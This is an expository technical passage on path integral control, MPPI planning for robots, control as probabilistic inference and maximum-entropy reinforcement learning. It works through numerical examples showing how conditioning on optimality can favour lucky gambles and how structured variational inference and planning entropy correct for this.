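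The effective sample size measures how many paths contribute to the average. For weights w it is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of paths if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single path has all the weight.

In the earlier one-target example, a particle should finish near zero, and α = 1. If the particle starts at 2 with one unit of time left, the optimal first push is −1. For a large sample of uncontrolled paths, the effective fraction is 0.87 × exp(−2/(3ν)).

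| Noise variance ν | Effective fraction | Paths needed for 100 effective ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 225 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 91,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.00000002% | 500 billion |

The optimally controlled particle finishes around 1. When ν is 1, noise often carries an uncontrolled particle that far. When ν is 0.03, that distance is almost six standard deviations, so the few simulated paths that go furthest in the right direction get nearly all the weight.

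In *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015), Kappen and Ruiz describe how hard it is to avoid the difficulty of sampling. Adding noise raises λ and makes sampling easier, but it also makes the system harder to steer, so the controller must apply stronger controls. This requires a smaller penalty on control, which lowers λ again.

### Why the best controller is also the best sampler

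A better solution is importance sampling, which means simulating paths with some control u already switched on and then correcting the weights. The correction adds the logarithm of the ratio of path probabilities, from Girsanov's theorem, to the cost of each path. With λ = ν = 1, the corrected cost is

S = R(τ) + ∫ ½u² dt + ∫ u dξ,

and the weight is exp(−S). With enough paths, the weighted average is the same for any reasonable u, but some choices need far fewer paths than others. In the example above, simulating with a constant push of −1 gives an effective fraction of 87% at every noise level. Simulating with the optimal control, which also responds to where the particle is, gives 100%.

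Thijssen and Kappen (2014), in *Path integral control and state-dependent feedback*, proved that for path integral problems in general, S is the same for every path under the optimal control and equals the optimal cost. This is the continuous-time version of the two-step walker's constant total cost. S is constant because its last integral cancels the variation that the noise causes in the other terms. All the weights are then equal, so a single path is enough.

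A nearly optimal control also makes sampling efficient. If its squared difference from the optimal control is always at most ε divided by the length of the horizon, the effective fraction of samples is more than 1 − ε.

Thijssen and Kappen tested this on a quantity that fluctuates in proportion to its size, as a share price does. It starts at 0.5, with a penalty for finishing away from 1. They fitted several kinds of controller, estimating each from 10,000 paths, and compared them with the known optimum.

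| Controller | Expected cost | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.53 | 34% |
| Depends only on time | 5.14 | 42% |
| Linear in the state | 1.51 | 88% |
| Quadratic in the state | 1.46 | 95% |
| Logarithmic in the state (the correct form) | 1.42 | 99.1% |
| Exact optimum | 1.42 | 99.3% |

Letting the control depend on the state gives the largest improvement. The exact optimum falls slightly short of 100%, presumably because the simulation uses small but finite time steps.

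Kappen's 2020 lecture generalizes this to the rule that better controllers are better samplers. The rule can fail away from the optimum. Suppose there are two equally good targets, and a controller always steers to the left one but otherwise follows the posterior. Its expected cost is only λ log 2 above the optimum, but it almost never samples trajectories that end at the right target, which make up half of the posterior.

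We don't know the optimal control in advance, so we start with a rough controller, use it to generate paths, fit a better controller to the weighted paths, and repeat. Kappen and Ruiz fit the controller by gradient descent on KL(p* ‖ p), where p is the path distribution under the current controller, using the weighted paths in place of samples from the posterior p*. Each step makes the controller push more in the directions that the noise pushed the low-cost paths.

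Kappen and Ruiz used the method to train a controller to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, sampling 500 paths for each gradient step. The effective sample size settled at about 80% of the maximum, and the controller learned to swing the pendulum up from either side. However, they noted that the fluctuations were large for such a small problem. In his lecture, Kappen also warns of a bootstrapping problem, in which a poor first controller produces poor samples and the method then learns another poor controller from them.

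The same technique helps with ordinary inference, where there is nothing to control. Kappen and Ruiz estimated the activity of two simulated neurons from 12 noisy observations of one of them, using an artificial control to steer the simulated paths toward the observations. A control that depended on the state gave an effective fraction of 60%, compared with about 29% for one that depended only on time.

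### Learning from trials and replanning on the move

Evangelos Theodorou, Jonas Buchli and Stefan Schaal turned the path integral into a learning algorithm called policy improvement with path integrals, or PI². *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (2016) sets out a version for robots:

1. Run the current policy several times on the robot, with random variation in the commands.
2. For each run and each time step, add up the cost from that step onward.
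3. Turn these costs into exponential weights, so that cheaper runs count for more.
4. Use the weighted runs to set the average command at each time step, and how much it varies, then start again.

PI² doesn't need a model of the robot, because the robot itself generates the samples. Kappen and colleagues mention that Theodorou's group applied the method to a walking robot dog.

According to *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Updates for Trajectory-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2017), minimising cost under a limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy gives the same update. The previous policy therefore serves as the passive dynamics, which change every round. If each round reproduced its posterior exactly, ten rounds at temperature λ would have the same effect as one round at λ/10. Repeating the update moves the robot toward the lowest-cost behaviour and away from the posterior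 for the original passive dynamics.

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses simulated runs instead, and plans while the robot is moving. It keeps a plan for the next few seconds and simulates many random variations of it. It replaces the plan with the average of these variations, weighted by exp(−cost/λ), and carries out the first action. It then shifts the plan forward by one step, observes the new state and starts again. The simulations are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

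Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derived a version of MPPI from the discrete-time posterior. The system may respond to its inputs in any way, but the noise must enter through the inputs. They defended this assumption for their test car by noting that its steering and throttle motors never hit their commanded positions exactly. They then looked for the plan whose noisy versions are closest to the posterior. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, that plan is the posterior average, which they estimated from the weighted samples.

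In tests, the algorithm drove a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt track, replanning 40 times a second and covering more than 100 kilometres in over 1,700 laps. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) reports that the same kind of controller samples more than a thousand trajectories each time it replans. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) reports that the controller could drive the car up to and beyond the limits of the tyres' grip.

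Sampling helps most when small changes to the plan don't show how to improve it. Layeghi and colleagues compared MPPI with iLQG, a standard method that uses derivatives, on four simulated tasks. Both always swung up a pole on a cart, but iLQG found a lower-cost solution and took 1.8 seconds to compute it, compared with 10 for MPPI. On two tasks in which a robot had to push or turn an object, MPPI always succeeded and iLQG never did. Until the robot touches the object, slightly different movements don't change the cost. On an obstacle course, MPPI succeeded in 25% of runs and iLQG in none. Combining the methods succeeded every time on all four tasks.

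### Recent results

MPPI is now a common planner for legged robots. *RAIBO-Wagon* (2026) uses it to steer a legged robot towing a wagon, and *WestWorld* (2026) uses it to plan with a learned model of how different robots move. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) uses it while searching through many candidate models on a graphics processor, so the planner can adapt when the robot's behaviour changes.

In many of these applications, the link to the posterior is looser than in Kappen's theory. *Gauss-Newton accelerated MPPI Control* (Homburger, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) describes MPPI as a random search method widely used for deterministic problems. The noise then only generates candidate plans, and the engineer chooses λ empirically.

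Choosing λ involves a trade-off, which Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026) analyse in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*. Even with infinitely many samples, the average plan differs from the best plan, and this error goes to zero as λ does. With M samples there is also a sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

4 u_max √( mN / (δ M f) ),

where u_max is the largest allowed control, m is the number of controls, N is the number of time steps, and f is the effective fraction. (Lei and colleagues write the bound with a different measure of spread, which is equivalent to 1/f.) So the sampling error depends on M × f, the number of effective samples, and f usually shrinks as λ falls. In their worst case, f is exp(−C²/λ²), where C is the largest possible cost. Halving the temperature then raises 1/f to the fourth power.

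These results assume a single best plan. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Fiedler and Borghi, 2026) makes the same assumption and also proves convergence at low temperatures. The assumption matters because MPPI averages plans. If a car is heading for a tree and swerving left is as good as swerving right, the average plan is to drive into the tree. In practice, random differences between the samples will usually favour one side, but this is not guaranteed.

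Robots with many joints are a harder test. In *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026), plain MPPI produced such noisy and unstable commands that a real Unitree H1, a human-sized walking robot, crashed. A method that included feedback in its sampled plans got the robot to walk across a room and put a cylinder in a cart, using only 32 samples per update. This fits Thijssen and Kappen's finding that sampling works much better with controls that respond to the state, although the feedback also steadies the robot directly.

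Other researchers try to find better plans to sample around. *RGB* (2026) trains a policy for a humanoid robot by reinforcement learning, then uses MPPI to sample variations of the actions that policy would take. Homburger and colleagues instead use the samples to estimate derivatives, and report that this makes MPPI much more efficient on large problems in simulation. Neither approach fixes a bad model or a slow control loop, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that faster hardware doesn't fix them either.

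## Treating reward as evidence in ordinary decision problems

In most decision problems, the controller picks an action, and the possible results of that action have fixed probabilities. The robot at the closed door can wait or push, but it can't change how often each one works. KL control doesn't cover such problems in general, but the idea of treating low cost as evidence is easy to extend to them. We add actions to the model, treat high reward as evidence, and calculate which actions are probable given that evidence. This works if every action has only one possible result, but it can select bad gambles when results depend on chance.

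### Conditioning on "yes"

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard version. The graph is a chain of states and actions, where the next state x′ depends on the current state x and action u through fixed probabilities p(x′ | x, u). Each step also has a yes-or-no node, the optimality variable, which serves the same purpose as the walker's bell. Given that step's state and action, the probability of "yes" is exp(r(x, u)).

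As before, we can shift all the rewards by a constant so that none is positive and exp(r) is a valid probability. The actions also need a prior, which is usually uniform. Levine points out that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because we can add the logarithm of any other prior to the reward.

Now condition on every optimality variable being "yes". If τ is a trajectory of states and actions, its posterior probability is

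p(τ | all yes) ∝ p(x₁) ∏ p(x′ | x, u) × exp(Σ r(x, u)),

where the product and the sum run over the steps. This has the same form as the posterior in KL control, q exp(−R)/Z, but q now includes actions chosen at random.

Backward messages turn this into a rule for acting. Let β(x, u, t) be the probability that all optimality variables from time t onward are "yes", given state x and action u. Leaving out the constant factor from the uniform prior,

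β(x, u, t) = exp(r(x, u)) Σ p(x′ | x, u) β(x′, t + 1),

β(x, t) = Σ β(x, u, t),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. At the last step, β(x, u, t) is just exp(r(x, u)). The posterior probability of action u in state x is β(x, u, t) / β(x, t).

In logarithms, with Q = log β(x, u, t) and V = log β(x, t), the recursion looks more like a Bellman equation:

V(x, t) = log Σ exp Q(x, u, t),

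Q(x, u, t) = r(x, u) + log Σ p(x′ | x, u) exp V(x′, t + 1).

The first line is a soft maximum. For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 3 it gives 3.13, and for values of 10 and 30 it gives almost exactly 30.

### When each action has one result

If the dynamics are deterministic, the sum over next states has a single term, and the second line becomes

Q(x, u, t) = r(x, u) + V(x′, t + 1).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for rewards, except that V is a soft maximum over actions instead of a hard one. It is called the soft Bellman backup.

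To find out what the resulting policy optimises, compare the posterior with the trajectories that an arbitrary policy π(u | x) produces. Every trajectory that can happen has posterior probability proportional to exp(Σ r), and π gives it a probability equal to the product of its action probabilities. Up to a constant, the KL divergence of the policy's trajectories from the posterior is therefore the average of Σ [log π(u | x) − r(x, u)]. Minimising it means maximising

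⟨ Σ [ r(x, u) + H(π(· | x)) ] ⟩,

where H is the entropy of the choice of action, −Σ π log π. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and log n if it picks among n actions with equal probability. Learning to maximise this sum is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The posterior policy makes the divergence zero, so with deterministic dynamics and a known starting state, conditioning on optimality solves the maximum-entropy problem exactly.

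For example, suppose an agent chooses once between guaranteed payments of 1 and 0.4. Under the posterior, the agent picks the larger one with probability e / (e + e^0.4) = 0.65. The expected reward is 0.79 and the entropy is 0.65. Their sum, 1.44, is the highest any policy can achieve.

The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random action, because with n actions H equals log n minus the KL divergence of π from the uniform distribution. Setting the probability of "yes" to exp(r/λ) multiplies the bonus by the temperature λ, and the policy approaches the ordinary optimum as λ goes to zero.

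Discounting is a less obvious source of randomness. Levine shows that weighting future rewards by a factor γ per step is equivalent to ending the problem with probability 1 − γ after each action. A deterministic problem therefore becomes stochastic, and conditioning on optimality also changes the probability that it ends.

### A lottery

Now replace the certain 0.4 with a lottery that has the same expected reward. The safe action still pays 1. The risky action pays 4 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. With λ = 1 and equal prior probabilities for the actions, Bayes' rule gives:

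| Outcome | Prior | exp(r) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, pays 1 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| Risky, pays 4 | 0.05 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Risky, pays 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

(Shifting the rewards would leave the last column unchanged.)

The posterior assigns probability 0.70 to the risky action. An agent that took the risky action with that probability would earn 0.58 on average, less than the 0.70 it would earn by choosing with a coin toss.

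The posterior favours the risky action because conditioning on a "yes" also changes the odds of the lottery. Given the risky action and a "yes", the probability of winning is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, instead of 0.1. If the world really behaved like that, the agent would earn 2.71 on average. The posterior correctly describes what someone probably did, given that things went well. Gamblers who won are overrepresented among people who have done very well, but that doesn't make gambling a good idea.

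The problem arises because the recursion takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Levine calls this backup optimistic because one excellent outcome can dominate it even if terrible outcomes are much more likely. The risky action has Q = log(0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9) = 1.85, compared with 1 for the safe one. For small gambles at temperature λ, such a backup gives roughly the expected reward plus the reward's variance divided by 2λ, so the agent treats uncertainty as a benefit.

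### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to look for the distribution closest to the posterior among those that a real policy could produce. Such a distribution has the form

p_π(τ) = p(x₁) ∏ p(x′ | x, u) π(u | x),

with the true dynamics and only the policy free to vary. This is structured variational inference, a version of variational inference in which the approximating family keeps some of the dependencies between variables.

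The true dynamics now appear in both distributions and cancel from the KL divergence. What remains is again expected reward plus entropy, but averaged over what would really happen. Solving backward from the last step gives

Q(x, u, t) = r(x, u) + Σ p(x′ | x, u) V(x′, t + 1).

The plain average replaces the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and V is still a soft maximum over actions. This is the soft Bellman backup for stochastic dynamics. The risky action has Q = 0.4, so the agent chooses it with probability e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e) = 0.35, the same probability it would give a certain payment of 0.4. The agent now earns 0.79 on average.

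The difference is greatest at low temperatures. The table shows the probability of the risky action.

| λ | Conditioning on optimality | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Lowering the temperature brings the repaired policy closer to the ordinary optimum, which is always to play safe, but it makes plain conditioning assign a higher probability to the wrong action.

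The approximation gives a better decision than the exact posterior because the restriction on the approximating family adds a fact that the conditioning left out, which is that the agent can't influence its luck. No policy can reproduce the posterior here, because no policy wins the lottery 86% of the time. Copying only the posterior's action probabilities doesn't give the nearest achievable distribution. At λ = 1, that means picking the risky action 70% of the time, which has a KL divergence of 1.02 from the posterior, compared with 0.77 for the repaired policy.

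Levine concedes that the repair is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", since it departs from simply writing down a model and conditioning on evidence. It is one of several kinds of inference that could be used for planning. The repair also requires care when the agent is unsure of the dynamics. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) points out that if the approximation treats them as another unknown to be fitted, the solution again leans toward high-value next states.

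### Why the same formula is right in KL control

The two-step walker's posterior also made good outcomes more likely, but it was the correct solution in that problem because the walker could change its transition probabilities by accepting a penalty.

Suppose the agent can change the lottery's odds, but the KL divergence of the new odds from the original ones is deducted from its reward. Raising the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.86 incurs a deduction of 1.58. The expected prize is then 3.43, which leaves 1.85 after the deduction. This is the Q-value that conditioning gave the risky action, and it is better than the safe payment of 1. An agent with this power should usually choose the lottery. For an agent without it, the Q-value of 1.85 assumes a change in the odds that the agent can't make.

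Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) point out in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* that even the discrete-time version of Kappen's Gaussian problem can require transitions that no action produces. Suppose a particle starts at 2, one step of noise has variance 1, and the end cost is x²/2. The posterior for its final position has mean 1 and variance 1/2. A push of −1 produces the right mean, but no push can reduce the variance. As Todorov explained, this mismatch disappears in continuous time.

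### From influence diagrams to Levine's review

People were using inference to make decisions well before anyone used exponentials of reward. An influence diagram is a graphical model with extra nodes for decisions and for the value of the outcome. Ross Shachter showed in the 1980s that one type of inference algorithm, which reverses links and removes nodes, could solve such diagrams. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) extended this to any inference algorithm.

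Cooper replaced the value node with a yes-or-no node, much like the optimality variable, but he made the probability of "yes" a *linear* function of value. In his example, values run from −3 to 7, so he adds 3 to each value and divides by 10 to get a probability. Given the available evidence, the better of two actions has a 0.51 probability of "yes", so its expected value is 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. Because the function is linear, the action with the highest probability of "yes" always has the highest expected value. In the lottery, the safe action would have a 0.25 probability of "yes" and the risky one 0.1.

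This is harder with a reward at every step, because conditioning on several "yes" answers multiplies their probabilities, while rewards add up. Taking exponentials of the rewards turns their sum into a product, which rescaling them linearly doesn't do. Cooper used a single value node for the whole problem and handled several decisions by alternating between maximising over a decision and summing over chance events. He acknowledged that this has the same general form as dynamic programming. Shachter and Peot published their own method in 1992.

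*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Hagai Attias (2003) with introducing planning as inference, and lists Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey (2006) among those who extended it. The method infers actions that fit preferred outcomes. The paper warns that if the goal is treated as something that has already happened, good outcomes can become likely under the posterior whatever the agent does. If the goal in the lottery were to win 4, for example, the posterior would assign probability 1 to both taking the risky action and winning.

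Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis on maximum causal entropy avoided the mistake. "Causal" means that the entropy counts only the randomness in each action, given what the agent has seen so far. It adds no bonus for randomness in the world's response, which the agent can't change. According to Levine, Ziebart also attached the weight exp(r) directly to each state and action instead of using optimality variables. This is mathematically equivalent but doesn't require the rewards to be negative.

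Rawlik and colleagues showed how to reach the ordinary optimum, without an entropy bonus, by repeating this kind of inference. They hold the dynamics fixed, find the policy whose trajectories are closest to the posterior, and make that policy the prior for the next round. The expected cost never rises between rounds, and it converges to the lowest that any policy can achieve if the first policy gives every action some probability. In the lottery, each round multiplies the odds of the risky action by e^−0.6, or 0.55. Its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.35 after one round, 0.23 after two, and 0.002 after ten.

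They also studied repeating the plain conditioning instead. This converges to the policy that maximises λ log⟨exp(r/λ)⟩, a known objective in risk-sensitive control. In the lottery at λ = 1, the odds of the risky action more than double every round, and its probability is 0.986 after five rounds.

At a high enough temperature this objective is close to expected reward, so repeated conditioning can also find nearly optimal policies. For the lottery, it converges to the safe action if λ is above about 2. But at λ = 10 each round reduces the odds of the risky action by only 5%. This approach is attractive because each round is a standard inference problem, for which many approximate algorithms already exist.

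Levine's 2018 review put the earlier work into one notation, presented the repair as structured variational inference, and connected it to algorithms that use neural networks. Levine did not claim a fundamentally new connection between control and inference. The simplest of these algorithms are ordinary reinforcement learning methods with log π(u | x) subtracted from the reward at each step, which gives unlikely actions a bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm of this family, trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ).

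### Luck in current training methods

Conditioning on success is now a common way to train AI models. Developers generate many attempts at a task, keep the ones that succeed and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning of this kind never lowers the success rate, even when outcomes depend partly on chance.

Russo's guarantee doesn't contradict the lottery example, because it applies to success itself, or to a reward converted linearly to a probability of success, as in Cooper's method. With success probabilities of 0.25 for the safe action and 0.1 for the risky one, the posterior picks the risky action 29% of the time, and the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.83. Every successful attempt at the risky action won the lottery, and an imitator "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it, but the policy still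 improves because the safe action succeeds more often.

So conditioning alone does not cause the failure. If the chance of "yes" is proportional to exp(r), conditioning raises the average of exp(r), from 4.54 to 5.27 in the lottery. The average reward falls because the evidence measures exp(r) rather than r.

A threshold can cause the same problem. If only rewards above 2 count as success, the posterior puts all its probability on the risky action. Russo gives an example with 100 options, 99 of which have an average reward of 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. The other reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds help to single out the reliable option, but raising the threshold too far favors the volatile options and makes the policy worse.

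Imitation can reproduce everything about the successful attempts of a language model that only writes text, but an agent that uses tools may succeed partly by luck, which imitation can't reproduce. De Vries and colleagues compare how several training methods respond to luck. They find that exponential weighting is risk-seeking without limit, while GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, is risk-neutral. DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, is risk-seeking only to a bounded degree. The same is true of their own method, which keeps the best few attempts from each small batch.

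The lottery shows why selection pressure matters for methods based on rankings. If an agent chooses at random and we keep the better of two attempts, the risky action accounts for 30% of the attempts we keep. If we keep the best of 20, it accounts for 64%, and nearly all of those risky attempts are lucky wins. But a prize of 400 would give the same percentages as a prize of 4, so one enormous win can't dominate as it does with exponential weights.

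### When the entropy bonus misleads

Holding the dynamics fixed removes the optimism about luck but keeps the entropy bonus. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the bonus can also lead to bad decisions, even when only the agent's own choices are random.

Their toy problem has two steps, and at each one the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number at the first step leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. An agent that simply maximises reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero.

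With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the soft values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. The good state requires precise actions, so the agent must give up most of its entropy there, while in the bad state it can take any action and collect the full entropy bonus. The exact maximum-entropy policy therefore chooses the bad state 57% of the time. SAC, which was limited to a bell-shaped action distribution, chose it almost every time. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

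In this example the problem goes away if λ is below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues show that, for any temperature, one can choose the penalty in the bad state so that the two objectives have different optima. More generally, they prove that one can add states to any decision problem with continuous actions so that the ordinary optimum stays the same while the maximum-entropy optimum becomes as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. More training wouldn't help, since the policy it aims for is the bad one. The added states are contrived, though, so we can't infer from the theorem how often this happens in practice.

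In their simulations, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point the vehicle was about to leave its path, and only a small range of actions would bring it back. SAC steered it further away, toward states where many actions had similar values. A second network, trained on the same data without the entropy term, gave the highest value to actions that would have returned the vehicle to the path.

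Zhang and colleagues changed SAC to use this second network wherever the two sets of values differed greatly, and this mostly corrected its driving and flying. They don't propose this as a practical algorithm, because the comparison is hard to make when there are many possible actions. Adjusting the temperature automatically, by the same amount in every state, helped on some of the difficult tasks but still didn't beat PPO.

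SAC did better on three other tasks. In one, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal and was rewarded for each bit of progress. PPO settled on moving straight toward the wall and stopped exploring, while the entropy bonus kept SAC trying other directions until it found a way around.

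## Which kind of inference planning is

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations on the same graph of states, actions and rewards. In *What type of inference is planning?* (2024), Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues show that four of these calculations differ only in how they count entropy. Planning is a distinct type of inference whenever the results of actions depend on chance.

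### Four calculations for one journey

Suppose a traveller can try to get home from the railway station, the bus stop or the roadside. At the station, the next train leaves from the left or the right platform with equal probability. A board shows which, and she gets home if she turns toward that platform. At the bus stop, either of two buses would take her home. Each has a 40% chance of being the next to arrive, and 20% of the time neither comes. At the roadside, a driver gives her a lift 60% of the time. She also turns left or right at the bus stop and the roadside, but the direction makes no difference there.

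Every trajectory that ends at home has a reward weight of 1, and every other trajectory has a weight of 0. The traveller chooses where to go and then which way to turn, so there are six possible action sequences.

Marginal inference, which is plain conditioning on optimality, sums the probabilities of all successful trajectories under all six sequences. The total is 3.8, or 0.63 if each sequence has a prior probability of one sixth. In the posterior, she goes to the station with probability 0.26, the bus stop with 0.42 and the roadside with 0.32.

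MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Here that is getting a lift, which has probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for catching the train from a particular platform and 0.4 for catching a particular bus.

Marginal MAP picks a sequence of actions in advance, summing over everything that could happen under it. With this method she goes to the bus stop, which has a value of 0.8 because both buses now count. Going to the station and turning left, whatever the board shows, gets her home only half the time.

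Planning picks a policy, and a policy can use the board. It sends her to the station, and she always gets home.

The difference between MAP and marginal MAP also matters outside planning. *Variational Algorithms for Marginal MAP* (Liu and Ihler, 2013) illustrates it with a weather example, and *Approximate MMAP by Marginal Search* (2020) adds numbers. It is sunny 60% of the time and rains the other 40%, and Alice drives to school on half of sunny days and 87.5% of rainy ones. The most probable combination is rain and driving, at 0.35, because sunny days split evenly between driving and walking, at 0.30 each. Predicting the weather from that combination gives rain, although sun is more likely.

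All four calculations combine the same weights by adding them, taking the largest, or both. Marginal inference only adds, and MAP only takes the largest. Marginal MAP adds over states for each action sequence, then takes the best sequence. Planning alternates between the two operations. It finds the best turn for each thing the board might show, averages the results, and then finds the best place to go. The order matters because an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Kappen and colleagues had this problem in mind when they objected to earlier inference methods for decisions over many steps.

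The least flexible kind of plan, a fixed sequence of actions, is the hardest to find. On a chain of states and actions, planning needs only one backward pass, because each state can be handled separately. Marginal MAP has to compare whole action sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. Liu and Ihler note that marginal MAP can be NP-hard even on graphs without loops, so no known method is fast in every case.

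### What the entropy terms do

Let f(τ) be the weight of a trajectory τ, which is the product of its transition probabilities and of exp(r/λ) at each step. For a trial distribution b over trajectories, a standard identity from variational inference says that

log Σ f(τ) = max over b of [ ⟨log f(τ)⟩ + H(b) ],

where H is the entropy and the best b is, as before, the posterior. Without the entropy term, the best b would put all its probability on the trajectory with the largest weight, and the answer would be the maximum of log f(τ). So the entropy is what turns a maximum into a sum, and removing the entropy of only some variables turns only their sums into maxima.

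Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write all four calculations this way. Each maximises ⟨log f(τ)⟩ plus one of the following, where the sums run over time steps:

- Marginal: H(x₁) + Σ H(x′, u | x)
- Planning: H(x₁) + Σ H(x′ | x, u)
- Marginal MAP: H(x₁) + Σ [ H(x′, u | x) − H(u) ]
- MAP: 0

Liu and Ihler had already derived the entropy term for marginal MAP, but the planning entropy is new. It measures how uncertain the next state is once the current state and action are known, so it includes the randomness of the environment but not of the agent's choices. The best policy is b(u | x), the probability of each action given the state in the best trial distribution.

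Compared with marginal inference, planning subtracts H(u | x) at each step and marginal MAP subtracts H(u). H(u) equals H(u | x) plus the mutual information between action and state, which measures how much the action depends on the state, so marginal MAP in effect penalizes a plan for reacting to the state. If the traveller follows the board, she is equally likely to turn left or right, so H(u) is log 2, but H(u | x) is zero because the board determines her turn. Subtracting log 2 halves the value of the train plan from 1 to 0.5, which is why marginal MAP prefers the bus.

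Since everything except the entropy is the same, a larger entropy term gives a larger value:

MAP and marginal (uniform prior) ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal (no prior).

For the traveller, the values are 0.6 and 0.63, then 0.8, 1 and 3.8. In general, either MAP or marginal inference with a uniform prior can give the larger value. If the starting state is known and each action has only one possible result, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, because the agent has nothing to react to and a list of actions is as good as a policy. Marginal inference still gives a different value, but if the reward is all or nothing, every trajectory in its posterior succeeds, so it also leads to good choices.

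Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude from the ordering that marginal MAP should generally plan at least as well as the other common types, because its value is closest to the true one from below. But a closer value does not guarantee a better choice. If nobody ever gives lifts, the most probable trajectory is to catch the train from one of the platforms. MAP then gives a value of 0.5 but leads the traveller to the station, where she can read the board and get home every time. Marginal MAP gives the closer value, 0.8, but leads her to the bus stop.

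### The price of imaginary luck

The planning entropy deals with the agent's choices, but the rewards are still inside an exponential. Multiplying the objective by λ and rearranging it makes the effect visible. Apart from a term for the starting state, marginal inference and planning both maximise

⟨Σ r⟩ + α Σ H(u | x) − λ Σ KL( b(x′ | x, u) ‖ p(x′ | x, u) ),

with α = λ for marginal inference and α = 0 for planning. (Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use λ for the inverse of the temperature.) The last term lets the trial distribution assume better luck than the world offers, at a price that only a KL controller could actually pay.

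The settings α and λ distinguish several problems that are easy to mix up. The last column gives the probability of the risky action in the earlier lottery.

| α | λ | What the calculation solves | Risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Conditioning on optimality | 0.70 |
| 1 | ∞ | Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (Levine's repair) | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | Planning for the average of exp(r) | 1 |
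| 0 | ∞ | Planning for expected reward | 0 |

As λ grows, so does the penalty on trial dynamics that make good outcomes more likely than they really are. In the limit, the trial dynamics have to match the real ones, and planning becomes a linear program that maximises ordinary expected reward.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) describes the planning term as a correction that penalises plans relying on lucky outcomes. The term does not do this on its own, since at λ = 1 the agent takes the gamble every time (third row of the table).

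### How the types compare in practice

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed value belief propagation for problems whose states have many components. It passes messages much as belief propagation does, but uses the planning entropy. It reproduces dynamic programming exactly in an ordinary Markov decision process, but is approximate when the state has several components, as belief propagation is on a graph with loops.

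The first experiment used 5,000 small problems, each with yes-or-no state components, two actions, four time steps and a single reward for reaching a target at the end. The problems were graded by randomness from 0, where every action has one result, to 1, where all results are equally likely. They were small enough to compute the exact answer for every type of inference. In the most random problems, value belief propagation chose better actions than exact marginal, MAP or marginal MAP inference, even though it was only approximate. In the least random ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. This fits the theory, because both are nearly equivalent to planning when there is little randomness, and the exact versions have no approximation error.

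Another task isolates reactivity. An agent moves among six locations and must finish at location 0. It also controls a knob that starts at 5. At that setting it can jump to any location, but the jump that leads to location 0 depends on where it is, and arriving there early sends it to a random location. With the knob at 0, every jump leads to location 0. Finishing there earns 1 if the knob is at 5 and 0.33 if it is lower.

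Value belief propagation left the knob alone, waited, and made the right jump at the last step, earning a reward of 1. An idealised marginal MAP planner spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0, and earned 0.33. It replanned after every step, so it could have reacted at the end, but it computed each plan as if it would not. A perfect MAP planner would earn about 0.13 on average. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built the task to expose this weakness, so the result proves that the weakness exists but not that it is common. They point out that more states and a longer horizon would make the gap arbitrarily large.

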